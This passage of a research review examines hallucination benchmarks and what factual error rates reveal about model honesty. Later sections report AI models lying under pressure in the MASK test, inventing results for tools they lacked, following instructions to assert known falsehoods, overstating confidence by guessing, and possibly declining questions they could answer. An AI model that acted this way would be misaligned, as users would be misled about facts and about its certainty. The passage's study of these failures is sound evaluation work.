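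But the reply doesn't support the stronger claim that models know when a particular answer is false. The difference between detecting errors and detecting obscurity matters most for well-known subjects, where a model can give a wrong answer, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, while showing every sign of familiarity with the subject. Such subjects probably make up a larger share of users' questions than of a random sample from Wikidata, so a detector's score on a knowledge-base test may overstate how well it would protect users.

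Comparing right and wrong answers within one relation and at matched popularity could separate the two readings. If the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.5, the detector had been relying on obscurity and the relation. If the AUROC stayed well above that, the activations would contain some information about the answer itself. Nobody seems to have published this test at a large scale with a model's own answers, but several results come close.

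In the three-group study, associated errors and correct answers are nearly matched on popularity, since page views could not distinguish the two groups. The best detector scored 0.69 for Llama 3 and 0.63 for Mistral, so some signal beyond popularity seems to remain. That signal could come from the type of relation, since the study mixes four relations and models may be more accurate on spouses than on dates of birth. The comparison also leaves out unassociated errors about famous people, which may be easier to detect.

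Brzezinka's comparison of right and wrong answers about the 42 famous athletes controls for the question and, roughly, for fame. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, which is too unstable to settle whether models sense their own errors. Brzezinka reported the best of dozens of layers each time, and the same procedure scored between 0.67 and 0.82 with randomly shuffled labels.

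*Popular but Wrong* has far more data, and each of its sets covers one relation. A classifier using only the subject's popularity, measured by its number of language editions, sorted 64.5% of answers correctly into right and wrong. Adding the model's confidence raised this to 77.9%, with a gain of about 13 points in all three sets. Confidence therefore adds information that this measure of popularity lacks. Some of that information may still be familiarity, because confidence may track the model's exposure to an entity more closely than the number of language editions does. Co-occurrence on its own did slightly better than confidence, at 79.0%, but for films it comes close to looking up the answer, since a film's article normally names its director.

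The most tightly controlled experiment is in Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026). They paired true and false statements based on Wikidata facts in 37 relations, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". Both statements in a pair have the same subject and template, so neither the subject's obscurity nor the relation can show which one is false. The false answer is always the true answer for some other subject. They chose subjects from every level of fame and tested the probes on relations absent from the training data.

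With a million training examples, the AUROC rose from 0.82 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.94 for one with 72 billion. Each doubling of the parameter count cut the remaining gap to a perfect score by about 14%. This is strong evidence that a model's activations can contain information about whether a statement is true, and that larger models contain more of it. A little of the score comes from spelling. On the test relation for given names, a classifier that read only the text reached 0.85, presumably because a person's full name often contains the answer.

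Still, detecting a false statement in someone else's text is easier than detecting one's own error. Wu and Wei's false answers come from unrelated subjects, so many are implausible. In one test statement, Katheryn Hudson (the singer Katy Perry) is married to Mitzi Green instead of Russell Brand. A probe could reject this because the two names have no association, but that would not help it detect a plausible error, such as a model's answer that Obama was born in Chicago. Using the model's own wrong answers as the false statements would show whether the probe can also reject the errors the model makes.

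## Do the results carry over to questions that no knowledge base supplied?

A template question fixes the subject and the kind of fact, so the model can only answer or decline. People rarely use chatbots this way. They ask for an overview of a subject, for advice, or whether something in the news is true, which leaves much of the answer's content open. A model that often gets birthplaces wrong may rarely include one in its answers unless asked. Its error rate on PopQA could therefore differ greatly from the share of false statements in its ordinary answers.

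### Letting the model choose the facts

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested models without choosing which relations to ask about. Their benchmark, BeQu, gives a model the name of an entity and instructions to list every fact it knows about that entity as triples. The prompt mentions 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and it tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.

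The main set has 10,000 entities, drawn at random from the titles of Wikipedia articles. For each one, the researchers collected the article and up to 20 web pages, and a language model extracted about 110 reference facts from the article and from short snippets of the pages. A second model, Gemma 4, acts as the judge and compares the two sides in both directions:

precision = stated facts that the collected text supports / all stated facts

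recall = reference facts that the model's list supports / all reference facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. In a trial run on the Donald L. Conner House, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 listed only five facts and left out all three, which lowers its recall. GPT-5.4 gave the wrong architect and location, which lowers both its precision and its recall.

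Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the entities, five times each. The table shows some of the results. "Contradicted" is the share of stated facts that conflict with the collected text.

| Model | Facts per entity | Precision | Contradicted | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 8.8% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 6.7% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
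| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 14.4% | 24.6% | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 3.1% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 16 | 27.6% | 18.1% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

No model exceeded 35% recall, while precision reached up to 93%. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the models' main limitation is omitting facts rather than getting them wrong.

The low recall is only weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. About 85% of the reference facts come from web snippets, some of which are noisy or off-topic. When the researchers ran the web facts through their own precision test, the judge found support for only 56% of them. Also, a model that follows the prompt and lists ten facts about an obscure subject can't cover most of 110 reference facts.

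Recall also depends on how readily a model answers. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high increased its recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and reduced its precision from 85.3% to 76.9%. It returned empty lists for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Reasoning may have helped it recall some facts, but much of the change must come from returning fewer empty lists and giving longer answers about the other entities.

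Precision has a different weakness. A true statement counts as unsupported if the collected text doesn't mention it. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, and got no credit because the retrieved passages gave the location only as Kolkata. In the table, GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 20 points in precision, but the two differ by only 2 points in contradicted facts. The other 18 points come from statements that the text didn't address. Some of those are surely false, but the benchmark can't measure how many.

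The judge makes mistakes. People agreed with it on 80% of 200 facts, 84% for precision and 75% for recall. It seems too strict more often than too lenient, since it accepted 91.5% of the facts taken from the Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 Nano's 92.8% is therefore about as high as the test can measure. The judge accepted only 2.2% of facts in which the researchers had replaced the object with one from another entity, but such errors are often implausible and easy to reject.

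### What changes when nobody picks the relation

The sixteen relations in PopQA cover only a small part of what people write about an entity. Even the 20 most frequent relations account for just 15% of BeQu's reference facts. When GPT-5.4 could phrase facts freely, it used 3,347 different relations for about 500 entities. Many of these must be synonyms, such as "birthDate" and "dateOfBirth", but they are still far more varied than the relations in any template set.

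Giordano and Razniewski also ran a version of the test in which the model had to use a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages. This version is the part of BeQu most like a knowledge-base test. The "free" recall figures in the table are calculated from the published precision and F1.

| Model | Precision, free | Precision, fixed list | Recall, free | Recall, fixed list |
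|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 83.9% | 25% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.7% | 75.0% | 26% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 63.5% | 6% | 6.9% |

With the fixed list, all three models look more reliable, and the two stronger ones also look much less knowledgeable. The standard relations are probably easier to get right and to verify, since most pages about a person give an occupation. This doesn't show that template tests make models look too reliable, because in BeQu the model can skip a relation when it is unsure, whereas a template asks for a person's birthplace even if the model would never have volunteered it.

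Popularity also has a different effect when the questions are not fixed. On fixed questions, accuracy falls steeply from famous to obscure entities. Giordano and Razniewski sorted entities by the number of statements in their Wikidata entries. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% to 39%, while its precision stayed between 75% and 79%. Its output covered less about obscure entities but was almost as well supported. Precision did not stay flat for every model, though. DeepSeek's rose from 51% to 63%, while Llama 4 Scout hardly changed in either measure.

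It may not be quite right even for GPT-5.4. The 20 web pages hold a smaller share of what is known about a famous entity than about an obscure one, so more true statements about famous entities may go unsupported. Braslavski and colleagues also let models write freely, and found that GPT-5's claims were much less well supported for obscure rivers than for famous ones. Their rivers include far more obscure subjects than BeQu, which accepts an entity only if its article has at least 2,000 characters and its Wikidata entry has at least ten statements. BeQu's prompt also gives the model the option of writing nothing about unfamiliar subjects.

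The kind of entity still matters when the model picks the facts. In a second set, with 100 entities from each of ten classes, all three models tested did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 entities in any other class. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that it deliberately declined to discuss people, perhaps because of its safety training, rather than lacking the knowledge.

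The empty lists explain much of the low score. GPT-5.4's recall on people was 13.5%, but if the empty lists were counted as zero recall, it was about 20% on the 68 people for whom the model gave answers. The model may have had good reason to decline the other 32, since people seem to have been a hard class. Only 35% of DeepSeek's statements about the same people were supported, its lowest rate for any class. Asking GPT-5.4 direct questions about the 32 people would help show whether it lacked the knowledge or was being cautious.

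The ranking of models still depends on the mix of classes when the facts are chosen freely. GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 than DeepSeek in seven of the ten classes, but DeepSeek led on animals, plants and scientific concepts. A benchmark made up only of living species would therefore have ranked DeepSeek above GPT-5.4.

Finally, the researchers asked about 100 entities that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. GPT-5.4 stated facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. DeepSeek produced the most invented facts, 1,944 against Llama's 617, because it wrote about 45 for each entity it treated as real. The count is slightly unfair to the models, because any triple counts as invented, presumably even one that calls the entity fictional. One of the 100 names, "International Airport of Andorra", is also close to the name of a real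 airport across the border in Spain.

### Longer questions, with and without search

BeQu doesn't limit its questions to the relations in a knowledge base, but it still takes its entities from Wikipedia and filters them through Wikidata. People also ask about things that have no entry in either. *WildHallucinations*, a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, took its entities from real conversations between users and chatbots, and found that models hallucinated more about entities without a Wikipedia page. Any test that requires a Wikipedia page therefore leaves out some of the hardest subjects that people ask about.

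The 950 opening questions in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cover law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and aren't built around entities. One is whether a court would admit testimony that a defendant had planned to visit his mother in a distant city on the day of the alleged crime. A language model playing the user then generates two follow-up questions. Language models also wrote many of the opening questions, so the set resembles what professionals might ask but isn't a sample of real requests.

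The model must cite a source for each factual claim. For the three subjects other than programming, the researchers sample five claims from each reply, and an automatic judge searches the web and opens the cited documents, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or if the source doesn't support the claim. In programming, the whole reply fails if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist. These are the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

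| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are much higher than the share of false statements would be, because a true claim with the wrong source also counts as an error. Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and where it was published. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's wrong references from 28% to 6% of claims, but 52% of claims still contained something that the source didn't support, down from 74%.

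Search also moved Claude ahead of GPT-5.2, which had led without it. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cites encyclopaedias more often, while GPT more often cites research papers, whose PDFs the models can't open from the search results. Claude may therefore lead partly because it chooses easier sources.

Search looks much more effective on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 Thinking with search gets 95% right on SimpleQA, close to the highest score possible given the errors in the benchmark's answer key. Looking up a single fact is evidently much easier than writing several paragraphs in which every claim matches its source.

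The subject of a request can affect the hallucination rate as much as its form does. OpenAI measured seven of its models without web access on two older tests of long answers. On the concept questions in LongFact, a set about well-documented topics, the rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9%. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, they ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the seven, had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, so a low rate on one set of long answers, like a low rate on questions about capitals, can't be assumed to hold for other questions.

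HalluHard also detects errors that carry over from earlier replies, which single questions can't reveal. In the subjects that require citations, hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. In programming, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

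In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used templates themselves, asking the same questions about obscure real artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models usually declined to answer about the invented works but made up answers about the real ones. The researchers attribute this to obscure works leaving enough traces in the training text to encourage a guess but not enough to get it right. If so, a model's good score on non-existent entities, like those in BeQu, is weak evidence of how well it handles obscure real ones.

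### Claims in the news

Answers from a knowledge base are supposed to stay the same, but many things people ask a chatbot about are recent or disputed. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online about subjects including wars and a royal falling-out. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports a total of "dozens of major errors".

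Two days later, a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, produced more encouraging results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

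The two tests used different claims, which could explain why their results differ. Fact-checkers may already have written a lot about state propaganda, so a chatbot with web search can find the correction, while a fake image from the same week may have no correction at all. The selection of claims thus plays the same role here as the selection of entities in PopQA.

Full Fact has since begun a regular benchmark. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and marked the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report, describes the results as mixed. The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more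 sensitive questions.

A template set would miss their typical failures. Some answers presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it held in all four nations. PopQA's relations, such as author and capital, seldom change, and its key accepts a name with no qualification, so a model could do well on all of them and still give someone the wrong rule about voting.

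Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate. If a chatbot got 20 of them right, its true accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Asking them every day shows how stable the answers are, but it doesn't make the set any broader.

### Do different kinds of test rank models the same way?

The best comparison would put the same models through several kinds of test. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, did this with 13 models from 2024, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The benchmark has three parts:

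- 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951
- 250 requests for a paragraph or more, with each claim in the reply checked against Wikipedia
- questions about animals, medicines, businesses and other things that don't exist

The popularity effect also appears in the short questions, so it doesn't depend on templates. Bang and colleagues sorted the pages by how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links, and all 13 models answered more questions correctly about the more central pages. Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain this, since only about 2.8% of the reference answers the researchers checked were wrong.

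The table gives rank correlations between results on the short questions and results on the other two parts, calculated from the published scores. A positive correlation means that models that did better on one measure also tended to do better on the other.

| Ranking on short questions | Support for claims in long answers | Declining on non-existent entities |
|---|---|---|
| By accuracy | 0.49 | 0.05 |
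| By error rate | 0.58 | 0.84 |

A model's accuracy on short questions barely predicts whether it will invent facts about a non-existent animal, but its error rate predicts this well. With only 13 models, a correlation below about 0.56 could be due to chance. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 53%, but accepted 42% of the non-existent entities as real. The smallest Llama model got only 9% of the short questions right, mostly because it refused 83% of them, and it accepted 13% of the non-existent entities. Error rates on short questions and on invented entities both depend heavily on how readily a model answers, so it makes sense that they are correlated.

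None of these 13 models appears in HalluHard or in BeQu's main ranking of 20 models, but those two rankings have five models in common:

| Model | BeQu F1 | BeQu precision | HalluHard hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.452 | 64.0% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.340 | 55.1% | 75.8% (76.8% with reasoning) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.311 | above 73% | 75.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.213 | 77.4% | 79.5% |
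| GPT-5 Nano | 0.162 | 92.8% | 85.1% |

The F1 ranking matches the HalluHard ranking, apart from a near-tie between DeepSeek and GPT-5 Mini that depends on whether DeepSeek reasons first. Even with only five models, two unrelated rankings would agree this closely only about 4% of the time. The agreement probably reflects general ability, since both rankings place larger models above smaller ones within the Claude and GPT families, as most knowledge tests do. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which were tested in a smaller BeQu run with 200 entities, don't fit this pattern. Their recall was low in that run, so they reached an F1 of only 0.165 and 0.234. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 did better than all five models in the table, and GPT-5 did better than all but Gemini 3 Flash.

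Ranking the five models by precision in BeQu nearly reverses their order in HalluHard. GPT-5 Nano's statements are the best supported in BeQu and the worst supported in HalluHard. In BeQu, it can list four safe facts about an entity and stop, or return nothing. One HalluHard question, about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, calls for mechanisms, examples and sources, and a small model that attempts all of these will get many wrong.

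Direct comparisons between a template-built test and an open one are even rarer. KGHaluBench and HalluHard both place GPT-5 above GPT-5 Mini, but two tests can very easily agree on a single pair of models from one family. Nobody seems to have tested a large group of current models on both PopQA-style questions and open-ended requests about the same entities. Such a test would show directly whether models that get more template questions wrong also volunteer more falsehoods.

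## What can these error rates say about honesty?

A wrong answer can't show dishonesty by itself, because an answer key doesn't record what a model represents as true or how sure it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that helps show what other evidence is needed. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

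The answer key isn't at fault here, since Kalai presumably knows his own birthday. The model gave three different dates, which suggests that it was guessing, so it probably wasn't hiding the truth. But it misrepresented its own uncertainty by giving a date when the instruction allowed it to decline.

### From a wrong answer to a dishonest one

To conclude that a model misreported a fact, a researcher has to show that the answer key is right, that the model holds the true answer, that it could retrieve that answer when given the question, and that it could have declined to answer.

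The key alone can sink the argument, because faulty keys can account for most of the errors counted against a strong model.

When a model gives false answers about obscure entities, the weakest step in inferring dishonesty is usually the assumption that the model knows the true answers. Kalai and colleagues prove a result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, for models that have had only the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, such a model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The proof assumes that the text contains no errors and that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. It doesn't require the model to conceal anything, so ignorance alone can account for a good part of the error rate on obscure entities.

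A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored, as GPT-5 often did in WikiProfile when it answered without reasoning, and this kind of error is more like forgetting than lying.

Some tests give models no option to decline. PopQA never mentions one, and all fifteen solved examples given to the open models ended in an answer. A model that continues this pattern with a plausible occupation is following the format. Even a model that is allowed to decline needs some internal sign that it is about to be wrong, and the detectors researchers have trained respond largely to how obscure an entity is.

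Ignorance and failed recall lead to a false statement only when the model guesses. The table distinguishes the main reasons a model can give a wrong answer.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Does the model have the true answer? | What it misrepresents |
|---|---|---|
| It learned a falsehood from its training text | No, it has a false one | Nothing |
| It never learned the fact, and guesses | No | How sure it is |
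| It can't recall the fact, and guesses | Yes, but not in response to this question | How sure it is |
| It recalls the fact and states something else | Yes | The fact itself |

PopQA's script gives all four rows the same mark, but only the last row describes a lie in the ordinary sense. Guessing is a lesser fault, and it isn't a fault if the model says it is guessing. "Possibly in June, but I'm not sure" would have been an honest reply about Kalai's birthday.

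### How the rates respond to the questions

Suppose a model takes two tests of 100 questions each:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Error rate | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Harder set | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 50% |

In both tests, the model guesses wrongly on half the questions it fails to answer correctly. Its error rate is four times as high on the harder set because that set has four times as many such questions. Someone who read the error rate as a measure of honesty would conclude that harder questions had made the model less honest.

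The conditional hallucination rate is the better measure for this purpose, but it depends on the questions too. A model is more likely to guess when asked about a founding year than when asked about an obscure computer scientist. The overall rate is an average of the rates for the separate relations, each weighted by the number of its questions that the model failed.

Two models can therefore take the same test, behave identically on each relation and still get different conditional rates. Say both guess wrongly on 80% of the founding years they miss and on 20% of the people they miss. The weaker model misses 100 years and 300 people, which gives

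(80 + 60) / 400 = 35%

The stronger one misses the same 100 years but only 50 people, which gives

(80 + 10) / 150 = 60%

The stronger model looks far more inclined to bluff, although the only difference is that it knows more people.

The error rates also depend on the instructions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, every question about a computer scientist ends with an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. Li's questions about founding years lack this instruction, and a general instruction asks for direct, concise answers. The computer scientists make up 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers, so a conditional rate for those tiers combines questions that have the instruction with questions that don't. A test with a larger share of founding-year questions would very likely give higher rates.

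### Does declining show ignorance or policy?

All the models in Li's test received the same questions, and the differences between them are much too large for the mix of questions to explain. These are their conditional hallucination rates on the three hardest tiers:

| Models | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
| Smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
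| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Claude models | 3–28% |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 3–4% |

OpenAI's small models went from almost never declining to answer to almost always declining within one generation. A change this abrupt must come mostly from training in how to respond rather than from a difference in knowledge, since the earlier model, GPT-4.1 mini, also didn't know many of these facts but guessed at them instead of declining.

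Anthropic's models show how such a change can lower the overall score. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. The overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. Li describes the older model as bluffing where the newer one declined, but it can't only have been bluffing. The overall score is the plain average of seven tiers, so a score of 72.6% requires a total of 508 points. The four easiest tiers can supply at most 400 of them, so the other three must average at least 36%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore scored at least 36% on tier 5, unless it did better on harder questions than on easier ones. Claude Sonnet 4 answered only 15% of the tier 5 questions, so it can't have scored more than 15% there.

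Claude Sonnet 4 declined many questions that its predecessor could answer. Li thinks this mostly reflects a policy of declining and that the model probably still has the knowledge. But he points out that the older model's answers don't prove this, because a new model may have lost some facts.

Researchers could find out by requiring an answer to the questions a model has declined. With four options to choose from, a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right. If it got 60% right, the formula for guessing would put the share of declined facts it actually knew at

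(0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 47%

Li lists recovering such hidden knowledge as an open problem. GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people in BeQu, and it is likewise unclear whether the model has hidden knowledge of them.

"I don't know" is a statement that can be false, so abstentions also bear on honesty. A model that declines to give a date because it is only 60% sure is being cautious. A model that would give the right date every time but says it doesn't know is misreporting its knowledge, even though its error rate and its conditional hallucination rate both improve. In the same situation, "I'd rather not answer that" would be honest. Grading both replies simply as abstentions hides this difference.

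### What the scoring rewards

Developers choose how readily a model declines to answer, and the tests they want it to do well on may influence that choice. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests wrongly encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

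"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a reply of fair quality that contains false statements.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs p points, an answer that has probability c of being right earns on average

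c − p(1 − c)

This beats the zero points for declining only if

c > p / (1 + p)

With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and giving the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that declines at 60% confidence and one that answers at 40% may both be behaving sensibly under different assumptions about it. Stating the threshold also gives evaluators a check, because at least 90% of the answers a model gives under a 90% threshold should be right.

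The algebra is correct, but it describes what a model would do if it were trained to maximise such scores. How far this explains real hallucinations depends on how developers train their models. GPT-5 mini and nano rarely guess on obscure questions even though the popular benchmarks reward guessing, so the incentive alone doesn't determine whether a model guesses. But developers whose models honestly abstain more often have to accept lower scores on most leaderboards.

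Training can contain the same incentive. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the standard reward for models that learn to reason as a mark for right or wrong. It considers replacing this with a proper scoring rule, under which the model also states its confidence and does best on average by stating the true probability that it is right. One such rule, log-loss, gives a penalty of −ln(q) for a right answer stated with confidence q and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.67 when it claims 60% confidence and 1.23 when it claims 95%, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward.

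Li's estimates of model size show how much the penalty for wrong answers can affect a comparison of models, even when each model's answers stay the same. Without a penalty, the estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1, which hardly ever declines to answer, and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7, which often does. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, both estimates are 1.2 trillion. With a two-point penalty, the estimate is 1.5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1.

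### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is the best-known factual test that penalises errors. Its questions, by Jackson and colleagues, cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 for version 1.1, released in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and repaired some ambiguous or wrong ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

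The main result is the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. The difference implies that it got about 12% wrong and that the other 9% were partly correct or not attempted. Its conditional hallucination rate, which the test reports separately, must then be about 12/21, or 57%, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%.

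Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest conditional rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, and its name suggests a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters. In a June 2026 snapshot of the older version, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place at 1%. A model can get a low rate just by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate is not a sign of knowledge and may be only weak evidence of self-knowledge.

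The conditional rate is easy to misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but this rate applies only to questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, so it answered at most 2.3% of them wrongly.

The conditional hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9% of questions that it had declined or answered partly, and changed in no other way. It would then get 88% right and 12% wrong. Its net score would rise from 67 to 76, but its conditional hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, because all its remaining failures would be wrong answers.

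This affects the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 now gets about 10.0 points from the two together, but would get 8.8 after learning those answers. The net score doesn't have this flaw, but it is the same for a model with 67% right and none wrong and one with 79% right and 12% wrong. Readers need the three underlying percentages to tell such models apart.

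### Tests that establish what the model believes

None of these scores can detect a model that knows the truth and states something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) describes a direct test for this, with more than 1,500 examples. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. Researchers then ask it about the same matter three times without any pressure and treat its neutral answers as its belief. A second model judges what position each reply takes, and a vague reply such as "some people say" counts as taking none.

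Suppose a model playing a travel agent's assistant tells a customer that Bergen is the capital of Norway. The model has lied if it answers "Oslo" when asked neutrally, but it is honest and mistaken if it answers "Bergen" each time. MASK reports honesty and accuracy separately, so it doesn't count the mistake as a lie. PopQA would mark "Bergen" wrong in both cases.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK. Five are pressure to deny a widely documented fact, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to invent statistics, to stand by a falsehood the model has already stated, and to produce disinformation. In the sixth, a private instruction gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. Researchers don't have to establish what the model believes in this case, because the facts are in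 its prompt. The doubts about storage and recall that weaken any inference from a knowledge-base error therefore don't apply.

MASK can miss some confident guesses, which knowledge-base tests are best at detecting. DeepSeek gave its three birthdays without any pressure to lie. Because the dates disagree, a test that looks for a stable belief would presumably find none for them to contradict, yet the model still gave a reader false confidence. Asking a question repeatedly can also make a habit of guessing look like a belief, as with a model that always infers French from the name Jean Marais. Some of the pressure in MASK comes from instructions to play a role, and people may disagree about whether a false statement made in a role counts as a lie. A low rate of lying in MASK and a low rate of guessing on obscure facts are therefore evidence about different parts of honesty, and a model could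 have either without the other.

### What developers report

Developers often combine these kinds of evidence in their system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the following results together. The last column shows the best earlier Claude model on each measure.

| Measure | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
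|---|---|---|
| Correct on 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | about 41% |
| Correct on SimpleQA Verified | 70.2% | about 46% |
| Honest about false premises | 80.0% | 76.0% |

The summary lists MASK alongside them. The first two rows show that the newer model stores or retrieves many more facts, but they are weak evidence that it is more honest, because a share of correct answers doesn't show whether the model guessed or declined to answer the rest. The measure that comes closer to honesty improved by four points, much less than accuracy did.

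The same card contains a more telling test of honesty. Some prompts called for a tool that the model didn't have, such as a database, and earlier models often invented results as if the tool had run. Claude Mythos Preview avoided this in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The model can tell from its context whether a tool is available, so ignorance of an obscure fact doesn't explain the invented results.

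Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the two kinds of evidence separately. Under pressure, the model was less honest than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. On factual questions without search, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, slightly more than half of the extra answers were wrong. The result under pressure is evidence of misreporting, while the factual result mainly shows that the model answers questions it is less sure about, which a user may or may not want.

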